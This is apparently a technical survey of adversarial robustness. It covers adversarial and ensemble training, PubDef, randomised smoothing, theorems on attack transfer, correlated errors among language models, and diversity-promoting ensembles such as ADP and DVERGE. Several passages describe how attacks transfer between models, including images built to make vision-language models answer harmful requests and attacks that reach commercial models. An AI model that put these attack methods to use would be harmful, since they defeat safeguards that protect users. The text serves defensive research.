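Adversarial training that uses less compute still gives much less robustness. In 2025, *Defense That Attacks* applied a fast variant to 36 ImageNet networks, training them against changes of up to 2 levels per pixel value. Their accuracy was 50 to 72 per cent on clean images and 20 to 41 per cent under a white-box attack with the same limit. When the attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels, accuracy fell to between 6 and 19 per cent.

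### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Early attempts to scale adversarial training to ImageNet used a single gradient step to find each alteration. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that a model trained this way can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by bending its loss surface near the training images so that a single step no longer finds a harmful alteration. This is a form of gradient masking. One such network seemed more robust than the undefended version, but its average input gradient was larger (0.17 against 0.10).

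Their remedy was to take some of the adversarial examples from other, already trained models. These models stay fixed, so the model in training cannot weaken their examples by distorting its own gradient. *Ensemble adversarial training* produces a single model, alternating at random between examples prepared on that model as it trains and on the fixed ones. A theorem in the paper bounds the error under a new transfer attack if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training.

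The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Inception ResNet v2, a large ImageNet network. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 of 256 levels. The transfer column shows accuracy under the most effective of 20 attacks built on models not used in training.

| Training | Clean | Single-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
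| Adversarial, own examples only | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

In the middle row, transferred attacks do more damage than the white-box one, which is the usual sign of masking. Ensemble adversarial training nearly closed that gap with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it gave no extra protection against stronger white-box attacks. Another network with ordinary single-step adversarial training had 73 per cent accuracy under the single-step attack but only 35 per cent under one of the stronger ones, and ensemble-trained models did about as badly.

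The defence came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3 per cent accuracy under other teams' transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 11.8 per cent under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly altered images before passing them to the released model, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6 per cent.

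The main assumption, that strong multi-step attacks transfer poorly, held in 2017 but not later. According to the paper's own 2020 revision, more elaborate transfer attacks had since significantly reduced the models' accuracy.

### PubDef and the choice of public surrogate

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers only attackers who use a downloaded public model as their surrogate and cannot train their own model or send the target many queries. The attacker therefore has a finite list of choices, each pairing a public model with an attack algorithm. The researchers treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a pair and the defender picks a model.

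In a small version of the game, the attacker had four public models and one algorithm. The defender had four models, each trained against attacks from one of the public ones, and could choose among them at random. With both sides playing optimally, the defender's expected accuracy was 73 per cent. A single model trained against all four attacks at once was between 90 and 96 per cent accurate against each. No efficient method is known for finding the optimal strategy when the defender can choose any parameters, so PubDef uses a simple rule, in most cases picking one attack at random at each training step.

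The choice of public models matters more than their number. PubDef uses one from each of four groups: ordinary models, models trained to withstand image corruption such as noise, and two groups of adversarially trained models, which differ in the measure of alteration size used in training. On CIFAR-10, omitting one of the adversarially trained groups lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 percentage points, and omitting the corruption group lowered it by 31.7. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

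Sitawarin and colleagues tested the result against 264 attacks, combining 24 public models with 11 algorithms, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one.

| Data | Undefended: clean / transfer | Adversarial training: clean / transfer | PubDef: clean / transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 0.0 | 85.3 / 68.8 | 96.1 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 76.2 / 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 36.2 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

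Nearly all of these attacks were absent from PubDef's training, which used only three or four of them. The researchers suspect that transferable alterations are more similar than people had thought. Attacks prepared on several public models did no better than the best attack from a single model, though the researchers left more sophisticated combinations for later work.

A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1,000 queries per image reduced it to 9 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise as a defence against queries raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 80 per cent, but lowered its clean accuracy to 89 per cent. PubDef's protection therefore depends on keeping the parameters secret and limiting queries. Sitawarin and colleagues also concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private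 surrogate, which might get past the defence. Bartoldson's model loses a little clean accuracy but does not depend on secrecy, since its 74 per cent accuracy was measured under white-box attack.

### Deepfake detectors and unfamiliar images

PubDef was trained and tested on images from the same collections. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) also tested models on images from a collection not used in training. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on FaceForensics++, using various mixtures of adversarial examples, and attacked them on images from that collection and from Celeb-DF-V2. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over three attacks.

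| Adversarial examples in training | Familiar images, same architecture | Familiar images, different architecture | Unfamiliar images, same architecture | Unfamiliar images, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| One multi-step attack, own architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Three attacks, own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks, all five architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

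On familiar images, training on adversarial examples from several architectures greatly improved protection against attacks from a different architecture. Variety in the attacks also mattered. When the researchers left one of the three out of training, it succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time on these images. On unfamiliar images, even the most varied training did not help, and adversarially trained detectors often did slightly worse than undefended ones.

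Serrano and colleagues use the second collection to represent an attacker without access to the defender's data. But the surrogates were trained on the same collection as the detectors, and only the attacked images came from the second. The experiment therefore measures how well robustness carries over to new images more than how well it holds against an attacker with different training data. Some of the errors on the second collection may also be unrelated to the attacks, because the detectors were much worse at judging unaltered images from it. All the attacks, including those the paper calls white-box, were generated using undefended versions of the detectors, so the 1.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the defended ones would perform against an adaptive attacker.

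### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training can also increase the risk to other people's models. *Defense That Attacks* measured this with four small surrogate designs and larger targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48 per cent accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13 per cent against attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. Ordinary targets averaged 33 and 27 per cent, respectively.

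The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely more on features that many models share. When classifying a picture of an ostrich, for example, one such network relied on the head, body and legs, while its normally trained version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Altering the animal's shape is more likely to fool other models than altering a texture that only one network uses. This evidence comes from a few example images, so it is suggestive at best.

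The 13 per cent figure suggests that publishing a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other developers' models. It does not mean that adversarial training fails within its intended limit, because the attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, eight times the limit used in training. PubDef's results support including robust models in a defender's training, since leaving out one of the adversarially trained groups reduced accuracy considerably.

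Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. Attacks crafted on an adversarially trained network caused 31 per cent error on another model, compared with 39 per cent for attacks crafted on the ordinary version. Their adversarially trained network had masked gradients, which produce weak attacks. A network that is actually smoother has gradients that are more useful to the attacker, as the account of surrogate variability would predict.

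### Randomised smoothing

The accuracies under attack given so far were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. *Randomised smoothing* is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with an ordinary model, and returns the most common answer.

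A small alteration can shift the proportions of these answers only so far, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *q* the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every alteration with a Euclidean length below

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*) ]

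where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If *σ* is 0.5, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, then *R* is about 0.64. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the alteration, so it covers white-box, transferred and adaptive attacks alike.

The certified alterations are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size could alter one colour value by half its range or, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, alter each by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The usual tests of adversarial training allow a far greater total distance, because every value can change by several levels.

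Larger certificates require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The model certified at a radius of 0.5 had 67 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. With four times as much noise, accuracy was 44 per cent, and the certificate at a radius of 2 covered 19 per cent of images. Certification is also slow, because the defender must estimate *p* by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate.

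Better handling of the noise has since improved these figures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71 per cent. The guarantee still covers only changes to inputs at the time of use, whereas certificates against poisoning cover changes to a limited number of training examples.

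## Model diversity: definitions, guarantees and limits

Unlike smoothness, model diversity helps only against attacks that must fool more than one model. A transfer attack has to work on both the surrogate and the target, and an attack on an ensemble has to fool enough members to change the combined answer. Defenders can also keep spare models and switch to one after an attacker has learned to fool the model in use.

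The same argument supports all three uses: an attack transfers between models only if they share a weakness, and diverse models do not share weaknesses, so no single attack can defeat them all. How much of this holds depends on what "diverse" means.

### Four meanings of diversity

Models can differ in their construction (random seeds, architectures or training data), their predictions on the same inputs, their input gradients, or their vulnerable features. Input gradients differ when the change that raises one model's loss fastest has little effect on another's. Vulnerable features differ when an attacker has to change different things about an input to fool each model. Defenders want different vulnerable features, because the models fail on different attacks only if those features differ. Developers use the other three as substitutes because they can control construction and measure predictions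 and gradients.

Construction is the weakest substitute, because two networks can differ internally and still compute the same function. Suppose one network computes two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, from an image and outputs the score *a* + 2*b*. Another computes *a*/2 and 2*b*, and outputs 2 × (*a*/2) + 1 × (2*b*). The score is the same for every image, so any altered image that fools one network also fools the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. If a network computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is its list of internal values, then a network with internal values *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and weights *Q*ᵀ*w* computes the same function, for any invertible matrix *Q*.

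Separately trained networks can come close to being exact copies like these. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the input images were at most slightly less effective on networks the attacker had not used than on those they had.

Differences in predictions are more informative about whether an attack will transfer, though still unreliable. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, compared between 100,000 and 1.5 million nearly equally accurate decision trees on each of six datasets. They attacked the best tree and tested the others on the same altered inputs. On four datasets, trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more from the best tree's resisted the attack better, with rank correlations above 0.7. On the other two, the correlation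 was weaker, and some trees resisted the attack despite making exactly the same predictions as the best tree on ordinary data.

Only disagreement on the altered inputs matters. If an attack makes one model wrong on a share *L* of them, and a second model disagrees with the first on a share *H*, the second model's error is at least *L* − *H*. For example, if the attack fools the first model on 90 per cent of the inputs and the two models disagree on 20 per cent, the second is wrong on at least 70 per cent. Defenders can measure this disagreement only for attacks they already have.

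Models can also disagree in a way that gives no protection. Two linear classifiers with parallel boundaries disagree on every input between those boundaries. But their gradients point the same way, so the same change pushes an input towards both boundaries.

### Testing the argument

The first premise, that transfer needs a shared weakness, is close to true by definition. If one altered image fools two models, both are weak at that image. But the causes may be unrelated, because a single alteration can combine a change that fools one model with a change that fools the other. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found this surprisingly easy. They looked for images that would make models with both image and text input answer harmful requests. For each of three sets of eight models, they found one image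 that worked on all eight, in about as many search steps as for a single model.

The second premise, that diverse models do not share weaknesses, is true only by definition when "diverse" means having different vulnerable features. It can be completely false for models that differ in construction, as with the two networks that have the same scores. For models with different gradients it is partly true, and some theorems describe when it holds.

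The conclusion, that one attack cannot defeat them all, needs more than a few differences between models. Hsu and colleagues consider *k* models that decide by majority vote, where an attack fools each one with probability at most *p*, and *p* is below one half. If the models fail independently of one another, the attack fools the majority with probability at most

[2√(*p*(1 − *p*))]ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and 101 models, that is about 0.015 per cent. If the failures of any two models can have a correlation of up to *ρ*, the bound becomes

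*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / { *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] + *k*(½ − *p*)² }

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the bound to 36 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 34 per cent. Part of the increase comes from a cruder method of proof, since the second formula gives 5 per cent even at zero correlation, but the 34 per cent floor is due to the correlation. Neither formula applies if an attacker can push *p* above one half by designing the alteration against the whole ensemble.

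### The TRS theorems

*TRS* (2021) introduces an ensemble training method of the same name and proves lower and upper bounds on transfer between two models. In these theorems, an attack transfers on an input if both models classify the original correctly and misclassify the altered version. The bounds depend on two properties of the models.

*Gradient similarity* is another name for gradient alignment. *S*ₘᵢₙ and *S*ₘₐₓ are its lowest and highest values over all inputs and labels. *Smoothness* limits how fast a gradient can turn or grow. A model is *β*-smooth if, for any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂,

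‖gradient at *x*₁ − gradient at *x*₂‖ ≤ *β* ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

A small *β* means a gently curving loss surface, and if *β* is zero the loss is a straight-line function of the input.

The lower bound has the form

probability of transfer ≥ *C* − *D* √(1 − *S*ₘᵢₙ)

*C* is higher when both models are accurate and the attack works well on the surrogate. If *C* is large and the gradients are similar everywhere, much of the attack must transfer. As the models become less smooth, *C* falls and *D* rises, which weakens the bound.

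The upper bound, for an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, is

probability of transfer ≤ (*ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂) / ( *ℓ* − *εB*[1 + √((1 + *S*ₘₐₓ)/2)] − *βε*² )

Here *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, *ε* is the maximum length of the alteration, and *B* is an upper limit on the size of either model's gradient. The quantity *ℓ* is the lowest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on any natural input, so a high *ℓ* means neither model comes close to a mistake on any of these inputs. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

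The square root comes from halving the angle between the two models' gradients. One alteration cannot point fully along two different gradients, and the best compromise lies halfway between them. If the cosine of the angle is *S*, the cosine of half that angle is √((1 + *S*)/2). For perpendicular gradients this is 0.71, so to first order a single alteration can have 71 per cent of its full effect on both models at once.

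To illustrate how much each part contributes, suppose that *ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ = 0.2, *ℓ* = 4, *εB* = 1 and *βε*² = 0.2.

| Models | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|
| Gradients in the same direction | 11.1 per cent |
| Perpendicular gradients | 9.6 per cent |
| Same direction, gradients half the size | 7.1 per cent |
| Perpendicular, but *βε*² raised to 2.2 | above 100 per cent, so no limit |

Making the gradients perpendicular reduces the gradient term in the denominator by 15 per cent, while halving their size halves it. In this formula, diversity contributes less than smoothness and gives no guarantee without it.

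*TRS* illustrates the failure with a drawing of two decision boundaries that lie very close together while the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. A case of this kind is easy to write down. Let an input consist of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *z* be a fine zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 and whose height never exceeds a tiny value *h*. Give the two models the losses

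½(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ½*z*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)  and  ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ½*z*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Where the zigzag slopes upwards, the first model's gradient is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). Where it slopes downwards, they swap. The gradients are therefore perpendicular everywhere except at the corners, but the two losses never differ by more than *h*. An alteration that raises one model's loss more than *h* above the point of misclassification therefore fools the other model too. Requiring smoothness excludes this example, because its gradients turn by a right angle at every corner. Dissimilar gradients can also fail to protect real networks. In the paper's tests, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had zero accuracy under several strong white-box attacks.

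The proof of the upper bound does not depend on how the attacker found the alteration, so the bound also covers attacks designed against both models together. However, it no longer applies if either model confidently misclassifies even one natural input, because *ℓ* is then close to zero. *S*ₘₐₓ, *B* and *β* are defined over every possible input, but a developer can only measure gradients on samples. As with alignment, a defender who does not know the attacker's surrogate cannot calculate the bound.

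The lower bound is even weaker. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, every successful attack transfers, but the formula gives a bound of zero or less. The reason is that *C* compares the input on which the target is hardest to fool with the input on which the surrogate is easiest to fool. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing which properties affect transfer than for predicting how often it happens.

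### Why models share weaknesses

The main objection to relying on diversity is that training for accuracy makes models alike. Another theorem in *TRS* shows this for two-class problems. If two classifiers are each wrong on at most a share *e* of natural inputs, they can disagree on at most 2*e* of them. Now suppose the attacker's altered inputs are distributed much like natural ones, so that the probability of any event differs by at most *ρ* between the two. The classifiers then disagree on at most 2*e* + *ρ* of the altered inputs, and an attack that fails on one model with probability *a* fails on the other with probability at most

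*a* + 2*e* + *ρ*

With *e* and *a* at 5 per cent and *ρ* at 10 per cent, an attack that works 95 per cent of the time on one model must work at least 75 per cent of the time on the other. The more accurate the models are, the less they can disagree.

If some test can reliably tell altered images from natural ones, *ρ* is close to 1 and the theorem implies nothing. Invisible pixel noise may well be detectable by such a test. The theorem is a better fit for attacks that use inputs that could pass as ordinary ones, such as a reworded email.

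In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation that does cover pixel noise. They argued that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can change, and that models learn to use these patterns because they improve accuracy. To show that these patterns carry real information, the researchers altered images slightly so that a model took them for another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained new models on them. The new models performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, although their training labels would have looked wrong to a person.

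If this is right, two models trained on similar data will tend to use the same fragile patterns whatever their architectures, and an attack that changes those patterns will fool both. PubDef's results fit this explanation, since it also protected against attacks from public models not used in its training. A developer could try to make models use different patterns, but removing useful patterns from a model may make it less accurate.

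In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike separately developed language models are, using ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

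Using different suppliers reduces this agreement only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

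Raw agreement can be misleading because accurate models agree more by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

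Independent models score 0. If the two models in the example agreed on 91 per cent of questions instead of 82, they would score 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 language models, the similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and preliminary results suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

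Neither study tested attacks, and models that choose the same wrong answers in an exam may not be fooled by the same altered inputs. Both studies also measured models from 2025 or earlier. Still, their results weaken the assumption that models from different companies fail independently, and suggest that the problem may grow as models improve.

### When attacks did not transfer

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who studied more than 40 vision-language models with public parameters and designed images to make them answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to prepare them but hardly ever on others, even when two models shared an image-processing component or a language model. Preparing an image on eight models at once did not make it transfer more widely.

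The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models had the same starting parameters and overlapping training data, an image prepared on one raised the other's score for harmful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the model it was prepared on. Further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40 per cent under attack and about 30 per cent without an attack. Images prepared on eight close relatives of a target scored near the maximum on most targets, but failed on a model that had gone through an extra training stage. The researchers did not claim that transfer attacks on such models were impossible.

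Gupta and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, attribute this to how the models process images. In many of these models, a separate component turns the image into internal values and passes them to the language model. An image attack therefore acts much like a direct change to the language model's internal values, which can differ between models that behave alike. This explanation is narrower than the claim that modest differences in construction are enough to stop an attack.

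For example, in the two networks with the same scores, adding 1 to the second internal number raises the first network's score by 2 but the second network's by only 1. If the internal values of one network are a random rotation of the other's, a change that harms one is as likely to help the other as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the other network is about √(2/(*πH*)) times the size of its effect on the first, where *H* is the number of internal values. With 512 values, that is 3.5 per cent.

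The experiments support this explanation. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, attacks on internal values mostly failed to transfer, although attacks on the images themselves succeeded. Gupta and colleagues also prepared text attacks on pairs of vision-language models from a group of 16 and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. Image attacks could also transfer if the models arranged their internal values similarly enough. A defender who tested only image attacks would therefore have overestimated the models' diversity, because they shared weaknesses to text attacks.

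Other image attacks have since transferred to commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whereas an earlier method had reached 22 per cent against Google's Bard. In *ADVEDM* (2025), two attacks on models that guide robots and similar agents lost about 20 and 30 per cent of their success when the attacker knew nothing about the target, but still worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These attacks aim to make a model misperceive an image, not answer harmful requests, so they do not contradict the earlier failures, but they do show that resistance to one kind of image attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. *PHANTOM* (2026), which covers nine white-box and six black-box models, also found that success depended heavily on the combination of model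 and attack.

### What a set of diverse models gives away

Hsu and colleagues study the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best model's. Developers usually produce many such models while choosing one to deploy. If an attacker learns to fool the deployed model, the developer can switch without retraining to another that is about as accurate.

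The benefit of model diversity varies. In one test with ten image classifiers, accuracy on unaltered images was 97 per cent. An attack reduced it to 44 per cent on the model it targeted and to 62 per cent on the other nine. Switching models therefore recovered 18 of the 53 percentage points lost, while the remaining two-thirds of the loss transferred. All ten models used the same fixed image-processing network, which may have limited how much their weaknesses could differ.

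An attacker who knows several of the models can look for alterations that fool them all. The researchers tested this with an exhaustive search on up to ten small decision trees, each trained on 100 examples. Such attacks did more harm across the set than an attack on the best tree alone, but their effect on each tree weakened as the number of trees grew. The researchers knew of no efficient way to run the search, so part of the protection comes from the computation it requires, and a faster method would weaken that protection.

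Releasing many diverse models also reveals more about their training data. Suppose a developer releases *m* of the *N* models in a set, chosen at random, and someone averages their predictions for an input. Let *p* be the true probability of a positive label for that input according to the training data, and let *μ* and *σ*² be the mean and variance of the predictions across the whole set. The expected error of the average is then at most

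√( (*p* − *μ*)² + (*N* − *m*)*σ*² / ((*N* − 1)*m*) )

If *N* is 1,000, *σ* is 0.3 and *μ* equals *p*, this limit is 0.30 for one model, 0.10 for nine and 0.03 for a hundred. Each extra model adds little when the models agree closely, since *σ* is then small, and adds more when they are diverse.

Hsu and colleagues also used an existing method to reconstruct the training examples from the released trees. They trained the trees on 100 examples and released up to 200 trees. The reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed widely than when they all resembled the best one. Releasing more trees, spread evenly across the set, raised the accuracy of the most robust tree under attack but also made the reconstruction more accurate. For the same increase in reconstruction accuracy, the gain in robustness was about twice as large on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, as on FICO, a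 dataset on credit risk.

Learning about the data as a whole differs from learning whether it included a particular person's record. Changing *K* of *n* training examples can remove models from the Rashomon set at a fixed tolerance, but raising the tolerance by 2*K*/*n* keeps them all in. With 10,000 examples, a single record therefore hardly affects the set. In tests on small neural networks, attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data sometimes did better as the number of models grew.

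One proposed defence is for organisations to keep a diverse set of models for their own use and limit how many they publish. Publishing fewer models also leaves attackers with fewer surrogates.

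## Ensembles built to resist transfer, and how they fared

Models trained separately on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so averaging several of them adds little protection. An average of eight ordinary networks was 94 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but misclassified every image under transferred attacks that could change each colour value by about 8 levels out of 255. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed several ways to train an ensemble's members together to be different enough to stop such attacks. The methods vary in the kind of difference they reward.

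### Different wrong answers

The earliest of these methods, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), rewards ensemble members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), who proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, reason that a successful attack makes one of the wrong classes the model's top answer. If one member's second choice for a dog picture is "frog" and another's is "ship", the same alteration is less likely to push both towards the same mistake.

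Each network gives every class a probability. Take the probabilities of the wrong classes only, scale the list to length 1, and make it a column of a matrix *V* with one column per network. The diversity of the ensemble is then

*D* = det(*V*ᵀ*V*)

This is 1 when the lists are all perpendicular and 0 when any two are the same. For two networks it equals 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Training minimises

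sum of the members' losses − *α* × entropy of the averaged prediction − *β* × log *D*

The entropy term rewards the ensemble for leaving some probability on the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues proved that without this term, the best solution puts all the probability on the right class and leaves nothing to diversify. When both terms are used with three networks and ten classes, each network ideally spreads its leftover probability over a different three of the nine wrong classes.

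An ADP ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks had slightly lower error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary ensemble (6.6 against 6.8 per cent) and took only about 10 per cent longer to train. Under a white-box attack that could change each colour value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the ordinary ensemble. When the attack could change each value by up to 0.02, the accuracies were 30 and 7 per cent.

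That attack ran for only ten steps. When *TRS* repeated the test at 0.01, accuracy was 9 per cent after 50 steps and 3 per cent after 1,000. ADP was also one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. The lesson they drew from it was only about which algorithm to use when searching for alterations and how long to run it.

The objective itself also has a gap, because it constrains only the members' outputs on training images. Members can rely on the same fragile patterns and still distribute their leftover probability differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, found signs of this when they attacked single members of an ADP ensemble. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the alterations that fooled one member also fooled another.

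### Misaligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise gradient alignment directly. Their method adds to the members' average loss a multiple of

log Σ exp(cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)), summed over all pairs of members

where *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are the input gradients of two members. The expression is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any pair, so training works hardest on the two members that are most alike. The researchers also trained on noisy copies of the images, to misalign the gradients in the area around each image as well as at the image itself.

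They tested ensembles of five on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using only transferred attacks. The attacker's surrogate was another ensemble of five with the same architecture and training data. For ResNet-20 networks, the method raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 9 to 50 per cent at a perturbation limit of 0.03, and from 3 to 12 per cent at 0.09. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89 to 84 per cent. Combining the method with ensemble adversarial training gave 71 per cent at 0.03, compared with 66 per cent for ensemble adversarial training alone.

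One of their control groups is relevant to the common advice to mix architectures. An ordinary ensemble with four different architectures among its five members scored 11 per cent at 0.03, hardly better than the 9 per cent for five networks of the same architecture. Mixing architectures gave almost no protection until training also pushed the gradients apart.

In Yang and colleagues' retest, however, the penalty didn't stop attacks from transferring between some pairs of members. In an ensemble of three, more than 80 per cent of the adversarial examples prepared on the first member fooled the second. Adding members lowered accuracy under transferred attacks with a perturbation size of 0.03, from 40 per cent with three members to 33 per cent with five and 22 per cent with eight.

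### Training on one another's weaknesses

DVERGE tries to separate the vulnerable features themselves. Suppose the training set contains a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. The developer alters the cat picture slightly until it produces nearly the same internal values in member *j* as the dog picture does. A person still sees a cat, but member *j* sees a dog, so the alteration has isolated patterns that *j* relies on and that a small change can fake. The other members then learn to call the altered picture a cat. Each member *i* minimises

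the average of Σ lossᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*), summed over all other members *j*

where *x*′ⱼ is the picture altered for member *j* and *y* is its true label. All the members go through this in turn, so each keeps moving away from the current weaknesses of the others.

DVERGE lets each member of an ensemble keep its fragile patterns, which adversarial training would remove, as long as the other members don't use the same ones. This helps preserve accuracy on ordinary images. In an ensemble of three, only 3 to 6 per cent of the alterations that fooled one member also fooled another. Training took 10.5 hours, only slightly less than the 11.5 hours for adversarial training and far more than the 1 hour for an ordinary ensemble.

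The table shows Yang and colleagues' accuracy results, in per cent, for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Under transferred attacks, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 altered versions correctly. In the "same defence" column, the attacker knows the training method and uses it to build the surrogates.

| Training | Unaltered | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, 0.03 | Transfer from same defence, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
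|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | – | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Diversity Training | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | – | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | – | 71.4 | 44.1 |

An attacker who knew the training method but none of the parameters could cut DVERGE's accuracy by more than half and Diversity Training's by about two-thirds. The figures against ordinary surrogates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know how the defender trains, which is an unsafe assumption for a published method. ADP did slightly better against surrogates trained with ADP than against ordinary ones, probably because ADP ensembles make poor surrogates. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP masks gradients, since at a perturbation limit of 0.02 an eight-member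 ADP ensemble had higher accuracy under white-box attack (4.9 per cent) than under transferred attack (0.4 per cent).

DVERGE improved as members were added. With eight members, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 was 65 per cent under transfer from ordinary ensembles, 32 per cent under transfer from the same defence and 11 per cent under white-box attack. But DVERGE did not reliably stop attacks from transferring between members. The developer chooses how far to alter the training images, and in a five-member ensemble trained with larger alterations, 79 per cent of one member's adversarial examples also fooled another member. Yang and colleagues did not explain this result.

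### Adding smoothness

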